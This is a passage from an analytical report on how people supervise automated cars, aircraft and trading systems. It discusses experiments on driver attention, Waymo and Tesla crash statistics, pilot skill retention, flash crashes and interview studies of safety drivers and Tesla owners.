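| 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | Watch the road | 5 |
| 30 | Half-hour class, including videos of obstacles the car would not detect | Watch the road | 7 |
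| 30 | The same class | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

In the group without reminders, 11 of the 30 participants looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, one of them for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. The researchers had forbidden phones, had asked everyone to supervise and were sitting in the car. The participants worked for a carmaker, and so many of them stopped watching within half an hour that individual carelessness is a poor general explanation.

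Reminders helped to keep drivers' eyes on the road. None of the 16 drivers in the second group looked away for more than eight seconds. They had also read fuller instructions, so the reminders may not explain all of the improvement. A researcher in the back seat watched the drivers' faces on video and triggered the reminders. This may have worked better than the camera and software in an ordinary car would.

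Yet 21 of the 76 drivers whose car did not brake for the obstacle hit it. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference, though groups of 30 people may have been too small to show a moderate benefit. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. On a scale from 1 to 7, these drivers rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided the obstacle.

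The detailed results make the role of attention less clear. Among the 60 drivers who took the class, about 6 of the 16 who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Looking away therefore still mattered. Some drivers may also have run out of time, since 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Drivers rated their trust after the event, when "I trusted the car" was also a convenient explanation for crashing.

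The experiment also had no group driving manually, and some people might have hit a suddenly revealed rubbish bag in any car. A few said they had thought a collision on the track would be harmless. Still, the interviews suggest that many of those who crashed likely did so because they wrongly expected the car to avoid the obstacle. One driver said they had been about to steer but thought the car would do it.

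A camera that follows a driver's eyes cannot detect that the driver is looking at a stationary car and waiting for the software to brake. This is a problem for carmakers that hope to solve inattention with cameras. The NTSB was still right to ask Ford for monitoring that catches long glances away from the road, because such glances are dangerous.

Another approach is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the computer takes over if the person is distracted. People then don't have to watch a machine for long periods, but the computer has to recognise distraction correctly. De Winter and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary supervision of automation in a simulator with 91 participants. In their design, the car does not announce whether the backup is active, because drivers who knew they had a backup might rely on it. Tests of this approach can be very easy. In *Adaptive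 automation*, each drive lasted under six minutes on a track with no other traffic or obstacles, and the experimenter scored participants on the distracting task, which gave them a reason to concentrate on it.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

Companies usually adopt automation because it improves ordinary work, so an experiment that tests only failures gives an incomplete picture. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) made the broadest comparison, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning call their criteria for choosing studies reasonable. Each experiment tested at least two amounts of automation. In a hospital, for example, software could point out a patient's abnormal symptoms, diagnose the illness, recommend a treatment or administer it, with each step counting as more automation than the one before.

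The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when performance tended to improve as automation increased. The average was 0.51 for routine work, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for work that people had to resume by hand after the automation broke down, across nine. Greater automation therefore improved routine performance fairly consistently. It worsened performance after a breakdown less consistently, in only five of the nine experiments.

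The trade-off was sharper in experiments comparing software that only supplied or analysed information with software that also chose what to do. The averages in these experiments were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. People who still have to choose each action probably have a better idea of what is happening, which is a plausible reason to leave some decisions to them. However, the −0.90 average appears to come from only two experiments, and the researchers found the pattern while looking for explanations afterwards.

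People who check an AI system's finished recommendation may examine the evidence less carefully than people who receive only the evidence. The 18 experiments are a reason to test for this, but they predate today's language models. In most of them the automation either worked or clearly broke down, whereas a language model can make a single error in a long, otherwise correct answer.

More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can work out from their parts. That is a good reason not to apply a figure such as −0.34 to an airliner or a power station, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the effect, particularly where experienced professionals show similar weaknesses.

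### What airline pilots retain

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew with different amounts of automation, navigated without the flight management computer and dealt with three instrument faults.

The pilots mostly flew well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and the flight director both off, yet when flying that way they rarely strayed from their course and usually kept to their assigned heights. They had more trouble keeping to their target speeds. When they abandoned a landing while hand-flying with the flight director and automatic throttle on, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 on basic instruments alone. Some of their trouble may therefore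 have come from mixing manual and automatic control, as it did for the Asiana crew.

The pilots did worse at navigation. None had recently practised with the older radio equipment, and only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the radio and fly to the beacon. They made more serious mistakes in keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

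The instrument faults produced a similar result. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what to do. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned height. When the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning sounded. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

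The last result makes it seem less likely that the crew of Air France 447 became confused because they were unusually weak pilots. It does not explain why the copilot pulled up, since 14 of the 16 pilots in the simulator lowered the nose at the first stall warning.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with full automation, compared with 7 percent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. The researchers suggest that pilots lose these mental skills when they stop following what the automation is doing.

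The experiment cannot confirm that explanation. It tested each pilot once, so it did not measure whether anyone's performance had declined, and it had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in older cockpits. Pilots who daydream more may also be less careful in general. The pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument faults at their airline did no better than the others, possibly because their training repeated a few familiar faults, which would not prepare them for a new one.

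### How the tests differ from real supervision

Nearly all the takeover experiments used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. Participants may therefore respond less urgently than they would on a road, which would make takeovers look slower than they are. The Volvo test used a real car, but there was no oncoming traffic, and the inflatable obstacle did not look much like a real vehicle. Volvo employees may also trust the company's cars more than other people do. Each of these differences could have raised the number of collisions.

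Short sessions probably have the opposite effect, because a driver who has used the same system every day for a year has had far more time to start trusting it than someone who has used it for half an hour. Complacency could therefore be worse on the road than in the laboratory. But experienced users may also have learned where their system tends to fail, which a newcomer on a test track has had no chance to do.

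Participants also know that somebody is watching them and usually suspect that something will happen, which should make them more alert than they would be alone in their own car. Most takeover experiments tested the same people in several conditions, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. Researchers also excluded drivers who never responded from the average, although these are the drivers who would crash. All of this makes the published times shorter than those for a first, unexpected takeover on the road.

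In Casner's experiment, the copilot worked for the researchers and would not point out mistakes or suggest solutions. The researchers had also switched off the system that announces instrument failures. These choices helped them measure what each pilot could do alone, but made errors more likely to continue than in a real cockpit, where a colleague or an alert might catch them.

The failure rate is the hardest difference between the laboratory and real work to remove. Participants may meet several faults in an hour, which gives them a reason to keep checking, so these experiments probably overestimate how closely people watch a machine that almost never fails. Making the failures realistically rare is impractical. If a system failed once in 1,000 hours, researchers would need an average of 2,000 half-hour sessions to observe one failure.

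## Statistics from roads, airlines and markets

Large fleets run long enough for even rare failures to appear. Case reports leave out the crashes that automation prevented, so on their own they can make a safe machine look dangerous. The strongest objection to them is that automation prevents more harm than it causes, and fleet records help to test this claim. The statistics support it well for Waymo's taxis but poorly for driver assistance. For aircraft and trading, the effect of automation is hard to separate from everything else that changed.

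### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from its published figures. The 95 percent intervals are rough and account only for chance variation in Waymo's own count.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
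|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of local traffic. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure because about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 700 and the reduction 74 percent, so the adjustment accounts for only part of the reduction.

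The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It uses the same basic method and divides the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In the newer figures, human drivers would have had 404 such crashes with injuries, and Waymo's cars had 15. The smallest reduction was in rear-end crashes, where human drivers would have had 169 and Waymo's cars had 88.

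Waymo employs the lead researchers and is the only source for the mileage. But the crash reports are public, and Waymo publishes the list of crashes it counted, so outsiders can check much of the work.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared the crash rates differently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They therefore did not have to estimate how many crashes human drivers fail to report, but they often had little detail on which to base their judgements.

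They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (95 percent interval 60 to 75). Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, almost the same as in Waymo's figures. The study is a preprint, so it has not yet completed journal review. It also relies on Waymo for the mileage, and two of its authors had worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

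The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the rate for human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, but much of it probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo's concentrates on the busy streets its taxis use. Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the driving its cars do, but it relies more on modelling. Both methods show a large reduction in injury crashes, 90 percent by Waymo's and 76 percent by the other, though neither figure is exact.

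### What the comparison leaves out

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. This cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags also deploy in empty Waymos, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by a similar proportion. Empty driving could also add traffic, but at about a fifth of the human injury rate, the taxis would increase injuries only if they drove more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

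Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended cars driven by humans, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's record has not borne out the former NHTSA adviser's earlier criticism in IEEE Spectrum that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Many of Waymo's remaining crashes are still of this kind. In Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment found that another vehicle had hit a Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

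A car can also contribute to a crash without touching another vehicle. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes on freeways and crashes in which nothing touches its car. The second exclusion is statistically fair, because police records also omit untouched vehicles, but it leaves out a kind of harm that cautious software may be especially likely to cause.

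The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace current traffic, but it does not show whether Waymo drives as well as a sober, attentive person, which was the disputed question in the Santa Monica collision.

### How many miles it takes to bound a death rate

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to measure them. Suppose a fleet causes *R* deaths per mile and each mile carries the same independent risk. In *n* miles the expected number of deaths is *nR*, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−*nR*). To conclude with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R*, this probability must be no more than 1 − *C*. Solving for the distance gives:

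*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars have a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This distance, *n*, is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the death rate. Kalra and Paddock of RAND made the calculation well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, which gives a range of 214 to 272 million miles.

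Waymo has now driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him and drove away. Waymo's software probably caused neither death, but statistics for human drivers also include drivers who were not at fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

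A local benchmark is fairer than the national one. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If the two crashes above are Waymo's only ones, the probability of two or fewer at the human rate is about 6 percent. That is encouraging but just misses the usual 5 percent standard, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

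Software updates weaken even this conclusion. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, arguing that smaller groups would give less certain results. This is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but the older miles came from different software, as Koopman noted of the school-bus violations. Understanding AI's estimate implies roughly 3.3 million miles a week. At that rate, one unchanged release would take more than a year and a half to cover 275 million miles.

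The release behind the school-bus violations was in use for about three months, or roughly 25 million miles at Waymo's pace that autumn. Even if it had been as deadly as average human driving, it would more likely than not have had no fatal crashes. Injury crashes are more useful over such a period. Waymo's usual rate would have produced about 17, so a release that doubled that rate would probably have stood out.

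### What the crash-reporting order collects

Most US figures on automated crashes depend on NHTSA's Standing General Order, which took effect in 2021. It requires companies to report crashes in which a system at Level 2 or above was on within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA designed it to find defects, and researchers have to clean the data extensively before using it to calculate crash rates. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those off public roads, without a real crash or without the automation in use left 736 they could assess. They judged only 159 of these serious enough for a person to report.

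The order does not require companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies release few or no figures, so outsiders usually cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash each company has. This method covers every company that files reports but cannot show how often any of them crashes. Companies also black out parts of their descriptions, and sometimes the whole description. The form does not distinguish a remote worker who drives the car from one who only answers its queries. Dangerous manoeuvres that do not cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus, do not appear in the reports.

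NHTSA's amendment to the order took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, driverless car companies reported any physical contact that caused or might have caused damage. The amendment set a minimum amount of damage, closer to the threshold for police reports. For driver assistance, companies no longer have to report a crash just because a vehicle was towed. Researchers no longer have to sort through hundreds of trivial scrapes, but a fall in reports after June 2025 does not necessarily mean that driving became safer. Crashes now too minor to report may also be early signs of a fault. The new form also dropped the zip code, which NHTSA restored that September.

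IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The obvious remedy is to require companies to report mileage by month, place and type of supervision. They already record this, so the cost should be small.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in Austin from the service's launch in June 2025 to January 2026, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Nine happened between July and November, over roughly 500,000 miles. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) contrasts this rate of one crash every 55,000 miles with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers.

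That contrast exaggerates the difference, because Tesla had to report many crashes that a private driver would not. The human figure also counts each crash once, although most crashes involve two or more vehicles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles if their crashes are counted by vehicle, as Tesla's are.

Waymo's raw reports are a better comparison. From 2021 to 2024, its driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Tesla's nine crashes work out to 18 per million miles, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 34, even though the amended order did not require it to report the most minor ones. Tesla also had a safety monitor in each car. The two companies drove in different places, at least one of Tesla's crashes was in a car park, and Tesla heavily redacts its reports. Still, Tesla's supervised taxis appear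 to have crashed more often per mile than Waymo's unsupervised ones.

On 22 July 2026 Tesla said its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" has no standard meaning, and the distance is too short to establish much. At the IIHS rate for human drivers in Austin, 1.42 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have about a 58 percent chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

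### Whether driver assistance reduces crashes

In July 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that driver assistance had prevented crashes in the Nissan and BMW cars they studied. IIHS president David Harkey called driver assistance a convenience feature rather than a safety technology. Automatic emergency braking, however, roughly halves the crashes in which a car runs into the one in front, according to Waymo. The difference is consistent with the experiments on supervision, because driver assistance relies on the driver to notice its failures, whereas emergency braking acts when the driver has failed to.

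Tesla claims a much larger benefit. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of the company, quotes its claim that Full Self-Driving has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if every crash is counted correctly, the comparison can mislead because people use the system on different roads from those where they drive themselves.

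Suppose that human drivers and an automated system both crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles on other roads. If the system drives 36 percent of its miles on other roads, as Tesla's did according to its November 2025 report, it averages 2.08 crashes per million miles. Human drivers who drive 60 percent of their miles on other roads average 2.8. The system appears 26 percent safer, although it is no safer on either kind of road.

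The cars and drivers being compared also differ. A Tesla is usually newer than the average American car and has more crash protection, so an equally severe collision may do less harm. Drivers choose when to use the system and can turn it off when conditions get difficult. They also correct its mistakes, so the crash record cannot show how the software would perform without them.

Critics can make the same error. Motorhead argues that Tesla's safety is getting worse, partly because Teslas using driver assistance had 950 crashes that set off airbags in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. But drivers also used the system more, and the share of miles driven off the highway rose to 42 percent. In the example above, the change in roads alone would raise the crash rate by about 9 percent. A fair study would compare similar cars on the same roads with and without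 the system, but Tesla has not released the data for one.

### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus groups jet airliners into four generations: the early jets, those with more integrated autopilots, those with electronic displays and flight management computers, and those with flight-envelope protection. Each generation has had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the one before. The Boeing 737 allows a narrower comparison because airlines have used its versions for similar work. In Boeing's summary of accidents from 1959 to 2013, the original models had 1.75 aircraft losses per million departures, the next series 0.54 and the one after that 0.27.

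Automation probably helped, but much else changed over those decades. Engines became more reliable, warning systems began alerting crews to high ground, and airlines improved their training. Old aircraft also often end up with poorer airlines that fly to less well-equipped airports. Comparing aircraft generations flown in the same years by similar airlines would remove some of these differences, but the newer aircraft would still have many improvements besides automation.

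The 737 MAX was an exception to the long decline in aircraft accidents. It had made roughly half a million flights when regulators grounded it, and two had ended in fatal crashes, a rate of about 4 per million. Two crashes give a very uncertain rate, but even the bottom of the 95 percent interval, about 0.5 per million, is above the previous series' rate of 0.27. The decline across many types of aircraft therefore did not guarantee that a new function in the latest type was safe.

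Accident rates also leave out near-disasters. In an accident table, the Lion Air flight on the day before the first MAX crash and the earlier Turkish Airlines landings with a faulty altimeter count as successes. Incident reports can cover these flights if crews file them.

### Counts of sudden price moves

Automation has also brought benefits in ordinary trading. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automated price quotes in 2003 and found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large stocks. This makes trading cheaper for investors.

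In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues counted crashes and spikes in US share prices that were too fast for people to intervene. To qualify, a share's price had to move at least ten times in a row in the same direction and change by more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 cases between 2006 and 2011, or around 14 every trading day. But most affected one stock briefly, and the count does not show who lost money or whether a program malfunctioned.

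Golub, Keane and Poon, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), attributed mini flash crashes mainly to market rules and to the division of trading among many exchanges, so speed alone does not identify the cause. They pointed to a type of order that lets a trader sweep through the waiting offers on one exchange without first checking for better prices elsewhere.

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018), examined which traders added to sudden price moves and which traded against them. They used Nasdaq records from 2008 and 2009 that separated high-frequency firms from other traders. When one stock moved sharply, the high-frequency firms on average traded against the move, buying as the price fell or selling as it rose. When several stocks moved sharply at once, the firms on balance added to the moves. The researchers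 found little evidence that high-frequency firms caused the extreme moves.

This helps explain why the average is good despite the 2010 flash crash. A firm can absorb selling in one stock because its total risk stays small. When many stocks fall together, its losses mount and it has to reduce its positions at the same time as other firms. Single-stock moves are far more common, so an average over all moves can hide what happens on the few days when investors most need buyers.

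### Good averages and repeated failures

A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a repeated fault. A fault that injured one person every 50 million miles would add 0.02 to Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, too little to notice. But the people exposed to it might all be children leaving school buses, and the company might be able to fix it in a week. The average rate is useful mainly for deciding whether to let the taxis operate, which is a separate decision from whether to fix that fault.

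Software errors can also repeat across cars in a way that human errors usually don't. If a release implements a school-bus law incorrectly, every car that receives it can make the same mistake. The mileage formula assumes that each mile carries an independent risk, so it cannot account for a bad update or a power failure that affects hundreds of cars at once.

A short trading record may also contain no large losses simply because they are rare. A trading system with a one in 1,000 chance of a disastrous failure each day has about a 78 percent chance of getting through a year of 250 trading days without one. By the formula used for road deaths, a firm would need about 3,000 trading days, or 12 years, without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the daily risk was below one in 1,000.

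Even 12 years might not have been enough for Knight Capital, because its risk rose sharply when the firm reused the old flag. No count of earlier successful days could have revealed that change. Market-wide statistics would not have helped either, since they measure prices and trading costs, not the condition of one firm's servers.

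## Interviews and surveys of people who work with automation

Crash rates include only the failures that nobody caught in time. They leave out the safety driver who brakes before the car reaches an obstacle, and the pilot who lands with a faulty altimeter and never reports it. Researchers have to question the people involved or watch them at work to learn about such cases.

### Safety drivers in China

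For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers in China between March and July 2022. They recruited the drivers through professional groups, social platforms and personal contacts, and asked participants to suggest others. Between them, the drivers had worked for eight companies, testing Level 3 or Level 4 cars on city streets. Seventeen still had the job and nine had left. Twenty-four of the 26 were men.

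Drivers had to keep the car safe and produce useful data, and these aims could conflict. One said his company wanted drivers to be slower to take over, because a driver who steps in at once prevents the engineers from seeing what the car would have done. Another said his manager told drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Drivers mostly ignored such guidance in a dangerous moment. Twenty-one of the 26 said they would rather take control in a risky situation even if the car might be making the right decision.

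Most of the drivers (24) said that supervising the car took more attention than driving it, and few said their attention faded over time. The experiments on long watches would suggest the opposite. Their working conditions may explain some of the difference, since these drivers faced busy streets and typically drove for no more than an hour before a break, whereas Vasquez was repeating a familiar route at night. But drivers also have a reason not to tell a stranger that they stopped watching, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. The Uber drivers caught breaking the phone ban might also have described themselves as attentive. Comparing the nine people who had left with those still employed would help to show how much fear of an employer affected the answers.

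Eight of the drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident, and two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. Under Chinese traffic law, the safety driver was liable for an offence even when the software caused it. One driver said his company paid compensation for such offences but could not restore the points on his licence. Another said that a driver who takes over just before a crash may be blamed for causing it, but that a driver who does nothing has failed to do the job.

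### Faults that drivers work around

Some faults persisted after drivers reported them. One driver said his team had repeatedly reported a problem at a particular intersection, but it still happened whenever the car approached. Another tested a car that an engineer had supposedly fixed remotely, and nearly hit an obstacle. After a software update, engineers usually gave drivers only a rough idea of what had changed, so drivers had to discover the new version's weaknesses while driving in traffic.

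Drivers filled the gaps informally, by comparing guesses about faults with colleagues and befriending engineers who were willing to explain things. They also learned to watch for vehicles behind them, because a cautious car that stops suddenly is easy to rear-end. Some took control because they were embarrassed by the car's behaviour and wanted to hide its shortcomings from other road users. The car records these takeovers, but an engineer reading the record later may not be able to tell why the driver intervened.

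Other knowledge never reached the engineers. One driver kept his theories about faults to himself until he was certain, because he was not a professional engineer. Another avoided asking their manager about simple problems for fear of looking incompetent. A company can therefore receive few reports of a fault that its drivers deal with every day.

### Tesla owners and their workarounds

Car owners have no employer to fear, and some were very frank in interviews. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users by video between February and June 2022. Most had access to FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving that also worked on city streets. The researchers recruited participants mainly through online Tesla communities. Of the participants, 91 percent were men and 30 percent were engineers.

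| What users described | Users who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Less mental or physical effort with Autopilot | 73 |
| Using Autopilot where Tesla had not designed it to work | 48 |
| Greater awareness of their surroundings with Autopilot | 47 |
| Failing to monitor Autopilot, including looking away from the road | 46 |
| More effort with FSD Beta | 25 |
| Driving with hands off the wheel for longer than Autopilot allowed | 21 |
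| Letting their minds wander or nodding off with Autopilot | 15 |

These numbers don't measure how common each behaviour is among Tesla drivers. Enthusiasts who join online groups and volunteer for a long interview may use the systems more adventurously than other owners or understand them better. Some interviewees may also have done these things without mentioning them, and the counts would leave those people out.

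One Tesla driver said he had gone 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Several hung weights on the steering wheel so that the car would detect a hand, and one had worked out how many pennies this took. Investigators had already criticised Tesla's steering-force check as too weak. The interviews show that some owners also defeated it deliberately, which clearer instructions would not have prevented.

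FSD Beta made more mistakes, and users watched it more closely. One user reported switching it off or overriding it 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Users said they kept both hands ready and their eyes on the road. This fits the finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people monitor automation better when its performance varies. So as a carmaker improves its software, drivers may relax well before the system is good enough to drive without them.

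Some of the corrections created new risks. Several users kept a foot over the accelerator instead of the brake so that they could respond when the car braked for no reason. This was a sensible response to the fault they met most often, but it would delay their braking for a real hazard because they would first have to move the foot to the brake. Others rested only one hand lightly on the wheel, because a firmer grip could switch the system off.

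Carmakers can make small steering corrections easier. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, whereas the Tesla and General Motors systems stop centring the car, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Drivers will probably make fewer small adjustments if they have to restart the system after each one.

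### Which answers to believe

The admissions in these interviews are more convincing than the praise, because an owner who likes Tesla has little reason to invent a story about falling asleep at the wheel. The 47 people who said Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings may have had more time to look around, but they couldn't report hazards they failed to notice. One user remembered running over a block of Styrofoam that neither he nor the car had detected in time, and he knew about the lapse only because he hit the block.

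Relying on participants' memories is another problem. They had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and described that experience in interviews of about 80 minutes. They probably remembered the frightening episodes better than the routine ones. Cameras in the cars would give a better estimate of how often people looked away. In Volvo's track experiment, more than a third of the drivers who received no reminders took long looks away from the road, which suggests that the behaviour the Tesla users described is not limited to a few unusual drivers.

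Later papers sometimes reuse earlier interviews. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) analyses 99 of the same 103 interviews, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation. New interviews can also go out of date quickly. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 users of Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving. The researchers stopped at 17 partly because they were hearing little new, and partly because further software updates might have meant that participants were describing different versions of the system.

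### The survey on treating cars as self-driving

In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53 percent of regular Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Users of all three systems also said they were more likely to do things such as eating or texting with the automation on than when driving unaided. The survey covered 600 active users, according to Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022).

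If each group had about 200 people, Nissan's much lower figure is very unlikely to be due to chance, while the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The reason for the differences is less clear. Torque News pointed to the names, since "Autopilot" suggests more ability than "ProPILOT Assist". But "Super Cruise" sounds like just a better cruise control, and its users had the highest figure. Super Cruise let people take their hands off the wheel, which may have encouraged them to think of the car as the driver.

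The owners differed too. Most Super Cruise users were men over 50, a quarter of Autopilot users were under 35, and ProPILOT Assist had roughly equal numbers of men and women. A fair comparison of the systems would have to account for these differences. Users can also be comfortable with an idea without acting on it, so the survey does not establish that half of Super Cruise users stopped watching the road. It does show that many regular users had an attitude the carmakers' warnings were meant to prevent.

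### What pilots do on ordinary flights

Aviation researchers have tried to rely less on what people say by combining several kinds of evidence. A working group of 34 members from government and industry studied how crews use automation to manage an aircraft's path and speed. Its report to the FAA (2013) contained 29 findings and 18 recommendations. According to NBAA (2014), the US business-aviation association, the group used worldwide data on accidents, incidents and normal flights, as well as interviews with manufacturers, airlines and training organisations.

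Each of these sources helps offset a weakness in another. An incident report exists only if somebody files it. Observers on a normal flight can see a mistake that the crew corrects and never mentions, though the crew may be more careful when watched. The organisations interviewed know how they intend pilots to use the equipment, but they have products, schedules and training programmes to defend.

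*Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a presentation that cites the report, lists among its lessons that pilots and air traffic controllers reduce risks "on a regular and ongoing basis". The crews who landed the Turkish Airlines aircraft safely despite its faulty altimeter had done this.

*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* also reports the working group's concern that pilots were losing knowledge and skills. Casner's simulator tests, published the following year, supported only part of this concern, because the pilots flew by hand better than they navigated or diagnosed faults. An airline that responded to the general concern by adding only manual flying practice might have trained the skill its pilots had kept best.

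### How trading firms watch and stop their systems

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) is based on 189 interviews that a research team conducted at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. Most were at algorithmic trading firms, and the rest included interviews with brokers, exchange officials and regulators. Firms usually tested a new strategy on past market data, then traded small amounts before increasing them. They also had kill switches, which cancel all of a firm's waiting orders at once.

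Such answers, like Knight Capital's compliance reviews, may be true but reveal little about how a firm would behave in an emergency. Min and Borch therefore looked more closely at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that has traded only with machine-learning models since 2014. They interviewed 18 of its staff, some more than once, visited the firm three times and read internal incident reports.

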